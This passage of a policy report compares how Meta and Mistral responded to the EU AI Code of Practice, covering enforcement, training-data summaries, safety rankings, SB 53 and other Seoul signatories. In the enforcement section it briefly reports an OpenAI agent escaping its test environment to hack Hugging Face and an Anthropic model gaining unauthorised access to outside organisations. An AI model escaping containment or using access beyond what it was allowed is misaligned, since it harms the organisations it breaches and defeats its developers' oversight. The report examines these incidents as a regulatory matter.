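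A general dislike of EU regulation explains more, because it would account for Meta rejecting all three chapters, and there is better evidence for it. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would work with President Trump to push back on countries trying to rein in social media platforms. In February Kaplan told his Brussels audience that European action against American technology companies was pushing the continent "to the sidelines". His July post began with Europe's direction on AI before turning to the Code.

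Kaplan made nearly the same complaint about overreach in July as he had in February, although the drafters had revised the text in between. Google acknowledged that the final version came closer to supporting innovation than the early ones. This suggests that Meta objected to the whole approach and that no likely redraft would have satisfied it, but Meta's lawyers may have found the final measures as unacceptable as the earlier ones.

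### Mistral's commercial interest

Mistral most plausibly signed for commercial reasons. Its customers include large European companies and the French Ministry of Defence, and such buyers tend to want a supplier whose legal position is clear. Mistral's playbook gives some support for this, listing "legal uncertainty that complicates contracts and customer relationships" among the company's own difficulties. The Commission promised signatories more legal certainty. Mistral never publicly connected that promise to its own difficulty, but the playbook passage is the closest thing to a stated reason for signing in its published record.

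Mistral also wants favourable treatment from the EU. In the playbook, it asks EU institutions to use European AI unless they can justify an exception, and it wants European-controlled companies to get preference in strategic public contracts. It describes public procurement as a market worth €2 trillion a year. A company making these requests would find it awkward to reject the Commission's flagship document on AI, particularly if Meta had accepted it. However, Mistral published the playbook after signing the Code, so it is better evidence of the company's general strategy than of its thinking in July 2025.

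The commercial explanation is weakened by the fact that several of the European companies Mistral might have wanted to please, including its customer Airbus and its later investor ASML, had just asked for the AI Act to be delayed. They may still have preferred a supplier that signed, since a company can dislike a law and want its suppliers to comply with it. But there is no public evidence that any customer asked Mistral to sign. Mistral may have signed simply because doing so imposed little immediate burden, since it may have had no model above the compute threshold at the time.

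### Why the stated reasons are weak evidence

A company feels bound by a commitment if it would keep it even when doing so became expensive. Public statements about signing are poor evidence of this, partly because both companies were still lobbying when they made them. Meta's Kaplan was addressing officials who would enforce the Act and might still amend it, and Mistral was asking for simpler rules and public contracts. Meta, Mistral and Google all complained that European rules were holding back AI, but only Meta refused the Code. Since the complaint did not predict which of them would sign, it is unlikely to predict which will comply.

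A company that expects to answer for every missed commitment has more reason to reject a demanding code than one that expects signing to have no consequences. Some of Meta's reluctance may therefore have reflected a belief that the Code would bind it in practice. Kaplan's post is consistent with that belief, but it is equally consistent with Meta wanting as little supervision as possible.

Mistral's reasons for signing are just as unclear. It may have intended to follow the Code, with the threat of fines under the Act as an incentive, or it may have judged that signing would demand little of it and refusing would look bad. Mistral had already signed the Seoul Commitments and then failed to publish the framework it had promised, and it did not explain that failure either.

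## What Meta and Mistral did once the EU rules applied

Meta and Mistral have had the same duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but only Mistral signed the Code. Their conduct since then is better evidence of whether signing made a difference than the reasons they gave for their decisions. If it did, Mistral would have met those duties sooner or more fully than Meta, or the Commission would have pressed Meta harder. There is little public sign of either. Mistral seems to have published its training-data summaries months late, and the two companies known to have received the Commission's questions about safety incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both signed the Code.

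### The legal calendar

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models that reach the EU market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply too |

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, before the EU rules applied, so it has until 2027 to publish a summary of that model's training data. Newer models such as Mistral Large 3 and Muse Spark had to comply from the day they reached the EU market, but the Commission could not penalise violations in the rules' first year.

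The Commission can now demand information, run its own tests on a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can fine a provider just for refusing an information request, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

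The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Meta's 2024 revenue was about $164 billion, so 3% would be nearly $5 billion. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, which probably still included Mistral in 2025.

### From informal talks to formal requests

During the first year, the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", in which it questioned providers informally and explained what it expected. It still tries these talks first and reserves its formal powers for cases where they fail.

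In March 2026 an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming in the talks, but that larger ones had hesitated to share information, including through the compulsory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The comment about larger providers could describe Meta or, equally, several large companies that had signed the Code.

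In October 2025, the Dutch privacy authority shared the findings of an investigation into chatbots' election advice with the Commission. In *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows*, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that the findings appeared to expose early violations of the AI Act and could create legal risk for all three companies. This was a journalist's interpretation of a privacy investigation, and the Commission does not appear to have acted on the findings.

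The AI Office has few people for this work. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Outsiders can help through two channels the office has opened, a confidential one for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a general-purpose model and want to report its provider, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

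The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than thirty companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission chose developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

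The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Access for outside evaluators is where the Code most clearly goes beyond the Act, but the Commission can still ask about it when a company refuses the Code.

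In October the Commission's Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests that Euronews linked to two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent its questions after finding the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models' use. The August requests covered the same subjects, so she may have been describing the same letters.

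The two cases may also show how far the law reaches. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model.

### Whether Meta has faced closer scrutiny

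Nobody has publicly confirmed that the Commission sent a formal request to Meta or Mistral. Euractiv asked Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about this in August, and none replied immediately.

Meta may plausibly have received the safety questions. It develops some of the most advanced models, and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) lists it with Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies whose models had been involved in recent hacking incidents. Virkkunen said that the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close contact with them for months. A company that had rejected the Code might be less likely to have had such contact. However, Meta could have talked to the AI Office without signing the Code, and OpenAI and Anthropic received the questions even though they had signed it.

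The Commission's spokesman warned in 2025 that companies outside the Code might face more scrutiny. The requests known so far followed security incidents and missing documents, which are unrelated to whether a company had signed. The AI Office may be treating Meta more strictly in private, but there is no public evidence of this.

The AI Office may be assessing Meta against the Code even though Meta refused to sign it. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". His firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he has probably seen how the office deals with them. If he is right, Meta has to explain its own methods in the Code's terms.

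### Training-data summaries

The summary of training content is the best public test of compliance, because the Act requires every provider to publish one. The Commission's template requires much less detail than a list of sources. For text, a provider ticks one of three size bands, the highest of which is more than 10 trillion tokens. According to Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, the provider also indicates whether it used public datasets, licensed data, its own web crawling, user data or synthetic data.

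Meta published a summary for Muse Spark. It released the model on 8 April 2026 and last updated the summary on 8 July, according to *Muse Spark* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin. Meta reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text, as well as images, audio, video and data from its users. AIAL scored the document itself 72% for transparency, 48% for usefulness and 35% for accessibility.

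Mistral was slower. It released its Mistral 3 family, including Large 3, on 2 December 2025. That month, the European think tank Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that Mistral and two other signatories had released new models without meaningful summaries, although they had committed to providing them by signing the Code. When Maynard compared companies in mid-2026, he still could not find a Mistral summary on the official template.

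By early August Mistral had published several summaries of training content. One of them, Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), covers Ministral 3 8B, a small model in the same family. Version 1 is dated 31 July 2025 but gives December 2025 as the date the model reached the EU market, so the year is probably a misprint for 2026. If so, Mistral finished the summary nearly eight months after releasing the model and two days before the Commission could start imposing fines.

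Maynard suggests that most of the missing companies were relying on the 2027 deadline for older models. That deadline did not apply to the models Mistral released in December 2025, but it may apply to part of the data behind them, because Mistral lists Mistral Small 3.1, from March 2025, as a model on which Ministral 3 8B depends. The summary for Mistral Small 3.1 may not be due until August 2027.

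Meta may also have been late, since the date of its last update does not show when the first version appeared. But Meta had a summary that used the template several weeks before enforcement began, even though it had not signed the Code. Mistral had signed a year earlier and apparently waited until just before penalties became possible. The approaching start of enforcement explains this timing better than signing the Code does.

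Meta and Mistral were typical in doing the minimum. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL gave the summaries an average grade of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. It praised Mistral for publishing separate summaries of related models, which can reveal differences between them, but found the documents hard to locate. Mistral also omitted the names of its web crawlers, which are requested in the template. Without those names, website owners cannot tell whether Mistral is collecting their content or block its crawlers.

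All of this information comes from the companies, and Maynard points out that nobody audits it. Readers also can't tell from the summaries whether a Mistral model exceeds the compute threshold for systemic risk, because the template's top band starts at 10 trillion tokens, far fewer than Large 3 would have needed to reach that threshold.

### Copyright policies, documentation and safety frameworks

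Outsiders can check much less of the rest. The Act requires a copyright policy but does not require the provider to publish it, and the Code only encourages signatories to publish a summary. The technical documentation is not public either, so outsiders cannot tell how complete a provider's files are.

The missing crawler names are the best available evidence on Mistral's copyright practice. The Code asks signatories to publish information about their crawlers, so Mistral appears to have met neither the template's requirements nor its own commitment under the Code. The omission does not show that its crawlers ignore website owners' instructions.

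Meta has published its 2026 safety framework and its reports on the Muse models, both of which cover severe risks. Mistral has published no comparable framework, although the Code may not have required it to.

### Models withheld from Europe

Meta began withholding some models from European developers before it refused the Code. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, and its main concern at the time was privacy law rather than the AI Act. The terms for Llama 3.2, released that September, withheld the rights to the multimodal versions from people living in the EU and companies based there.

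Meta applied the same exclusion to Llama 4 in April 2025. Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models, but European companies had no licence to build on them directly. This restriction already covered Meta's newest models when Kaplan warned three months later that the Code would hold back European businesses.

There is no clear evidence that the refusal led Meta to withhold anything further. Providers need a training-data summary only for models on the EU market, so the summary for Muse Spark suggests that Meta was offering the model there or preparing to.

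### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which compares companies' safety practices more broadly, ranked Meta fourth of nine companies and Mistral last. Seven independent AI researchers and governance experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read the evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators and awarded grades from A+ to F, which the institute averaged on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

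| Area | Meta | Mistral | Highest grade of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F | C+ |
| Current harms | D- | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | C- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | F | B |
| Information sharing | D+ | D- | B+ |
| Overall | D+ (1.32) | F (0.33) | C+ (2.66) |

Meta had risen from sixth place in the previous edition. The institute credited it with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders who report flaws related to catastrophic risks. It found Meta's whistleblower policy reasonable as written, but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute's first recommendation to Mistral was to publish a full safety framework, and it criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down and sometimes dismissing the risks of advanced AI.

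Part of the gap may be due to how much the companies told the institute. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai answered its questionnaire. Mistral did not, so the panel had to judge it on public material, and a company with sound but unpublished procedures would score badly on that basis. Meta's answers, though, were its own account of its practices.

The choice of indicators also favours some companies over others. One indicator is whether a company took part in the survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Two more cover the Seoul Commitments and the Code, so the index is not independent evidence of how seriously a company takes them. The institute also campaigns for stricter regulation. It keeps the seven reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

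The panel used evidence available up to 3 June 2026, so it could consider Meta's April framework and first report on Muse Spark, but not the open release in October. It graded Mistral before the company released Large 4 and before it seems to have published its training-data summaries. Those summaries might have improved Mistral's grade for information sharing, but they contain little that would improve its grades for safety frameworks or risk assessment.

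### Stanford's transparency index

A second comparison, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, also put Meta ahead of Mistral, although neither company did well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, and the average was about 41. Meta was in the middle group, which averaged 36. Mistral was in the bottom group, which averaged 15 and included xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney.

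The index covers much more than safety, including the sources of training data, the pay of the people who label it and the energy used in a training run. The researchers assessed Mistral's Medium 3, and Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* shows a score of zero on each of the first 26 indicators, which cover data, computing power and energy. The report quotes a help page on which Mistral stated, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The summaries of 2026, though sparse, were a change from that position.

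The companies' differing cooperation also affected this comparison. Meta submitted its own report on Llama 4, while the Stanford team had to compile Mistral's, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The team might have missed information that Mistral could have pointed out, but this is unlikely to explain Mistral's 26 zeros, given its stated policy on data.

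Both models came out before August 2025, so the scores show what each company disclosed voluntarily, not whether it complied with the AI Act. Mistral had disclosed less than Meta about how it made its models, though it too published the weights of many of them.

### California's SB 53

While the EU was preparing to enforce its rules, California turned the central promise made at Seoul into a legal duty for the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. A company belongs to this category if it meets two conditions:

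- it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning
- it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year

The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and how it applies safeguards. SB 53 lets the company choose the thresholds, as the Seoul pledge does, but it adds a penalty that the pledge lacks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. For Meta, that is small compared with the maximum EU fine.

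Meta easily meets the revenue condition. It does not appear to have disclosed how much compute it used for its Muse models, but in April 2026 it adopted 10^26 operations as one of the triggers for its own safety framework. This suggests that Meta expects the law to apply to it, if it does not already.

If so, Meta can no longer withdraw its framework, or change it without explaining why. A large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Meta's change log gives no reason for removing the instruction to stop development, so if the law already covered Meta in April, the company would have needed to publish a justification elsewhere.

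The law also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Meta's full report on Muse Spark is dated almost three weeks after the launch. Whether Meta missed the deadline depends on the model's training compute and on how much Meta disclosed on launch day.

California's SB 53 probably does not apply to Mistral, because training Large 4 probably took fewer than the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. Running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic for two months, the chips that trained the model would have performed only about half that many, and the further training before release would not make up the difference. Lower-precision arithmetic could double the chips' maximum speed, but real training runs fall well short of the maximum.

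A larger successor could exceed that threshold. California would then require Mistral to publish a report with each new frontier model, but would require a safety framework only if its revenue in the previous year had exceeded $500 million.

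## Explanations tested against the other Seoul signatories

Meta and Mistral differ in so many ways that comparing only the two cannot show why they made opposite choices. Eighteen other companies signed the Seoul Commitments, with different combinations of size, nationality and openness, so including them in the comparison can help separate the possible causes.

### The twenty signatories

The framework column follows METR's list of December 2025, just before California gave large developers a legal reason to publish frameworks. The Code column follows the European Commission's list of September 2026. The last three columns are approximate and describe the first half of 2025. "Mixed" means a company published the weights of some important models but also relied on closed ones.

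| Signatory | Safety framework | Code | Flagship model | Headquarters | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Signed | Closed | US | Over 10,000 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed | Closed | US | About 1,000 |
| Cohere | Yes | Signed | Open, non-commercial licence | Canada | Hundreds |
| Google | Yes | Signed | Closed | US | Over 10,000 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Signed | Mixed | US | Over 10,000 |
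| OpenAI | Yes | Signed | Closed | US | Thousands |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Closed | US | About 1,000 |
| Meta | Yes | Publicly refused | Open | US | Over 10,000 |
| G42 | Yes | Absent | Open | UAE | Thousands |
| Magic | Yes | Absent | Closed | US | Dozens |
| Naver | Yes | Absent | Closed | South Korea | Thousands |
| Nvidia | Yes | Absent | Open | US | Over 10,000 |
| IBM | Fell short | Signed | Open | US | Over 10,000 |
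| Mistral | No | Signed | Mixed | France | Hundreds |
| Samsung | Fell short | Absent | Closed | South Korea | Over 10,000 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No | Absent | Open | UAE | About 1,000 |
| Inflection AI | No | Absent | Closed | US | Dozens |
| Zhipu | No | Absent | Mixed | China | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | No | Absent | Open | China | Hundreds |
| 01.AI | No | Absent | Mixed | China | Hundreds |

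The European Commission listed 28 companies as full signatories in April 2026 and 21 in September, but the same eight Seoul signatories were on both lists.

Of the other twelve companies, only Meta appears to have publicly refused the whole Code. xAI publicly refused two of its three chapters. The remaining ten are absent from the list of signatories, which is much weaker evidence of an objection. A company with no general-purpose model on the EU market does not have to demonstrate compliance to the Commission. Magic, for example, had announced models but had not released one widely. That explanation fits Nvidia and MiniMax less well, because Europeans can download their models.

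Three of the four choices that Meta and Mistral made matched those of most similar signatories. Nine of the eleven American signatories, including Meta, published a framework. Five of the seven signatories with a few hundred staff or fewer, including Mistral, did not. Eight of the thirteen North American and European signatories, including Mistral, signed the whole Code. Meta's refusal to sign was the exception, so an explanation could fit the group well and still not account for that refusal.

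Five explanations seem worth testing, and each predicts something different about the twenty companies:

- If voluntary pledges constrain nobody, signatories should behave like companies that never signed.
- If open release makes safety promises costlier, developers of open models should publish frameworks and sign the Code less often.
- If small firms lack the staff, they should miss both commitments, and especially the longer Code.
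- If companies sign where their market and regulator are, European firms and those with a large European business should sign the Code.
- If companies accept rules they write themselves and resist rules written by others, they should publish their own frameworks but stay out of the Code.

### Whether the pledge changed anything

Twelve signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025. Four of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Magic, published early enough that they did not need the pledge to prompt them. The pledge could have prompted the other eight, including Meta. Seven of those eight published in 2025, which is consistent with the statement in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that companies announced over half of the known frameworks that year.

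A better test is to compare signatories with similar companies that never signed. The clearest such comparison is among Chinese developers, where signing made no visible difference. Stelling and colleagues report that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed but published nothing, while Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) scored 0.88 out of 4.3 and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87. The institute thought both scores largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies.

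The pledge probably influenced some companies and not others. The eight later frameworks are evidence against the claim that voluntary pledges constrain nobody. But publishing a framework requires little of companies, and they might behave differently when a promise requires more.

### The White House commitments

Companies' record on an earlier set of promises gives some evidence on this. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper for the 2025 AIES conference on AI and ethics, Wang, Huang and colleagues checked how far sixteen companies had kept eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Seven companies, including Meta, made the commitments in July 2023, eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Ten of the sixteen also signed the Seoul Commitments. Mistral did not make the White House commitments, so it has no score.

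The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. They looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. Meta scored 66.7% (20 of 30 questions), level with Amazon and behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

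Three of Meta's ten misses concerned the protection of model weights. These misses matter less for a company that gives its main models away, although Meta had also promised to protect weights it had not released. Meta said that publishing material about its models met the commitment to share safety information. The researchers credited that material as public reporting, but they wanted evidence that Meta had also shared information that was not public.

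Companies did best where a promise suited their own interests. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights. This supports a weaker form of the sceptical explanation, in which companies keep the parts of a voluntary promise that require little sacrifice and neglect the others.

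The scores cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, because Wang and colleagues had no comparison group of companies that had not signed. They also marked undisclosed practices as failures, even on security, where a company may have good reasons for secrecy. Some high scores mean little, such as the 92% average for watermarking, which was partly due to companies that made no audio or image models passing automatically.

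The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for those that signed in September. The researchers suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a good record partly reflects which companies chose to sign.

The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety frameworks. All six later had a Seoul framework, and all except Meta signed the Code. Membership may help companies keep promises, but the members are also among the richest developers, and some earned points in the study for belonging to the forum.

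### Open models

Seven of the nine companies with closed flagship models published a framework, compared with five of the eleven whose models were open or mixed. We would expect such a gap if open release made safety promises more burdensome. But if publication had nothing to do with openness, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in six. Three of the six open or mixed developers that didn't publish were Chinese. Without them, five of the eight remaining open or mixed developers published, and just over half of the gap disappears.

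Openness also seems to have little effect on what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks of the four open developers 24% (G42), 21% (Meta), 16% (Nvidia) and 8% (Cohere). The median of these scores is 18.5%, compared with 18% for the seven closed developers. Anthropic and OpenAI scored far above everyone else, but the other closed developers did no better than the open ones. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework, so that score deserves some caution. Without G42, the open median is 16%, still near the median for closed developers.

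Several cases count against this explanation. Meta published its framework when its best models were open. IBM signed the Code although it gives its Granite models away under a permissive licence. Inflection and Samsung had closed models but did not publish a full framework. Meta made its flagship model closed in April 2026 but was still not on the Commission's list of signatories five months later, so openness was not the only thing keeping it out.

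Openness also does not easily explain why Meta and Mistral reversed positions, since both were known for open models. It may still affect how a company writes or applies its framework, which a count of published documents would not show.

### Small staffs

Company size fits the publication record better. Only two of the seven companies with hundreds of staff or fewer published a framework, compared with ten of the thirteen larger ones. A small company has fewer people to write policies and run tests, and fewer lawyers concerned with what it has promised.

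However, Magic had only a few dozen staff and published its framework before it signed. Stelling and colleagues scored the framework at 11%, slightly above that of Naver, which had thousands of employees. Cohere also managed to publish one. IBM and Samsung had more than enough people but produced documents that fell short of what the pledge required. The Technology Innovation Institute is a research body of the Abu Dhabi government and could presumably have found the staff too.

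The explanation also fits the Code poorly, since the Code is much longer than the Seoul pledge and creates continuing work. Cohere and Mistral signed it, and so did small European developers that had not joined the Seoul pledge, such as Pleias in Paris. Many of them probably have to follow only the two general chapters, so signing may not have been very demanding.

A lack of staff may explain why Mistral missed the deadline, but not why it published nothing afterwards. The strongest evidence against the longer-term explanation is Mistral's growth. If staffing had been the obstacle, one would expect the company to have published a framework late, as it expanded.

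### Home governments and markets

None of the seven signatories from Asia signed the Code, while eight of the thirteen from North America and Europe signed all of it. This pattern, the clearest in the table, makes sense if companies sign to reassure European customers and regulators, since most of the Asian companies sell their AI mainly at home. This explanation also fits Mistral, whose customers and main regulator are in Europe.

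Meta is the main exception. It refused to sign the Code of Practice even though it has hundreds of millions of European users and risks a larger maximum fine than almost any other Seoul signatory. Nvidia and Samsung also do a lot of business in Europe, but mostly in hardware.

This explanation fits the Seoul pledge less well. South Korea co-hosted the summit, but only one of the two South Korean signatories, Naver, published a full framework. Mistral, which is based in Paris, missed a deadline tied to a summit there. A nearby government seems to matter only when it asks companies to keep their promises, and France did not publicly ask Mistral to do so.

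Three newer pledges help to test this explanation and the next one.

| Pledge | Origin | Seoul signatories that signed | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Drafted mainly by Mark Zuckerberg, according to press reports | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Agreed at a meeting hosted by President Macron | Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Google, Meta |
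| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit focused on British-American relations | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others | No full list available |

Mistral signed the Paris Call when the French president asked, as the home-government explanation predicts. But Google and Microsoft both sell AI in Europe, and only Microsoft signed. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but agreed no common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. Mistral therefore gave its home government another broad promise without having kept the more specific one it made at Seoul.

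Meta has not always gone along with its own government either. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was urging Meta in June 2026 to join a voluntary programme for reviewing new models. OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting their models. The request had nothing to do with European regulation, but Meta was still slower than its rivals to take part.

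### Rules written by others

Twelve signatories wrote a framework of their own, and only eight signed the whole Code. This is weak evidence that companies prefer rules they write themselves, because of the five that published a framework and signed no part of the Code, only Meta is known to have rejected it. The other four did not sign, but may have had other reasons.

Mistral and IBM did the opposite of what this explanation predicts. They signed a code that outsiders had drafted but did not produce the framework they were free to write themselves. Having a ready-made text may have made signing easier, because a company that signs the Code does not have to decide in public how much risk it will accept.

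Google is another difficult case, because it signed all three chapters despite its own objections. Its concerns included departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI code of practice*. Dislike of rules written by others was therefore not unusual among the companies, but few refused to sign because of it.

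The explanation fits Meta rather well. Meta published its own framework, rejected the EU's Code, and in September 2026 signed an accord that its chief executive had reportedly circulated in draft. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document with no penalties or timetable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and government officials helped to shape it.

Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a four-point plan that focuses on independent audits and internal controls. This suggests that Meta does not object to outside scrutiny in principle. Meta may care about who writes the terms, or it may prefer terms that are short and carry no penalty. Meta's chief executive wrote the accord and its terms were light, so it is consistent with either motive.

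Other companies' decisions to sign did not depend on who wrote the text. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the accord even though a competitor had drafted it. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although they had accepted a far more demanding code from the EU. The Dumfries House Principles support the same conclusion. An outside foundation wrote them, and LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* names five large AI companies among the signatories.

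### xAI's partial signature

xAI is the only company on the Commission's list that signed part of the Code. On 31 July 2025, two days before the AI Act's duties began, it said that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety chapter. It called the requirements in the other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation", as quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and described the copyright provisions as overreach.

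Outside experts wrote all three chapters of the EU Code, and xAI accepted the longest and most demanding one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies resist rules because outsiders wrote them. xAI seems to have objected to particular subjects, especially copyright, whereas Meta rejected every chapter.

xAI's conduct makes its signature less impressive. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share test results. The draft of that framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. In August, within weeks of signing the safety chapter, xAI published a final version without those thresholds, as Stelling and colleagues point out. They gave the framework 5% for its treatment of risks, the lowest score of the twelve.

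The safety chapter requires measurable risk tiers, so xAI may have kept thresholds in a confidential version for the AI Office. Its public standards became vaguer after it signed. By July 2026, xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's index and received an F. The institute found no procedure at xAI that linked a crossed threshold to a release decision. Signing the Code's most demanding chapter brought no visible improvement, at least in the first year.

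### Limits of the comparison

With twenty companies and five explanations, some patterns will appear by chance. Company size and an Asian headquarters predict publication equally well, because each divides the signatories into a group of thirteen, ten of which published, and a group of seven, two of which published. If either trait had no connection with publication, there would be about a 5% chance of a gap at least this large in the expected direction. But the boundary between large and small is arbitrary. Moving Anthropic, which had about a thousand staff, into the smaller group raises this chance to about 11%.

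The traits also overlap. The three Chinese companies are all fairly small, and all released at least some open models. Their failure to publish a safety framework therefore supports three explanations and cannot show which is right. Without them, only four small companies remain, two of which published a framework.

The British and South Korean governments assembled the original group of Seoul signatories, and each company decided whether to join. Neither signing the pledge nor facing the Code was random. Firms that already took safety seriously may have been readier to sign, which would make the pledge look more effective than it was. Others may have signed because they expected no consequences, which would have the opposite effect. Comparing the twenty companies cannot reveal which bias was larger.
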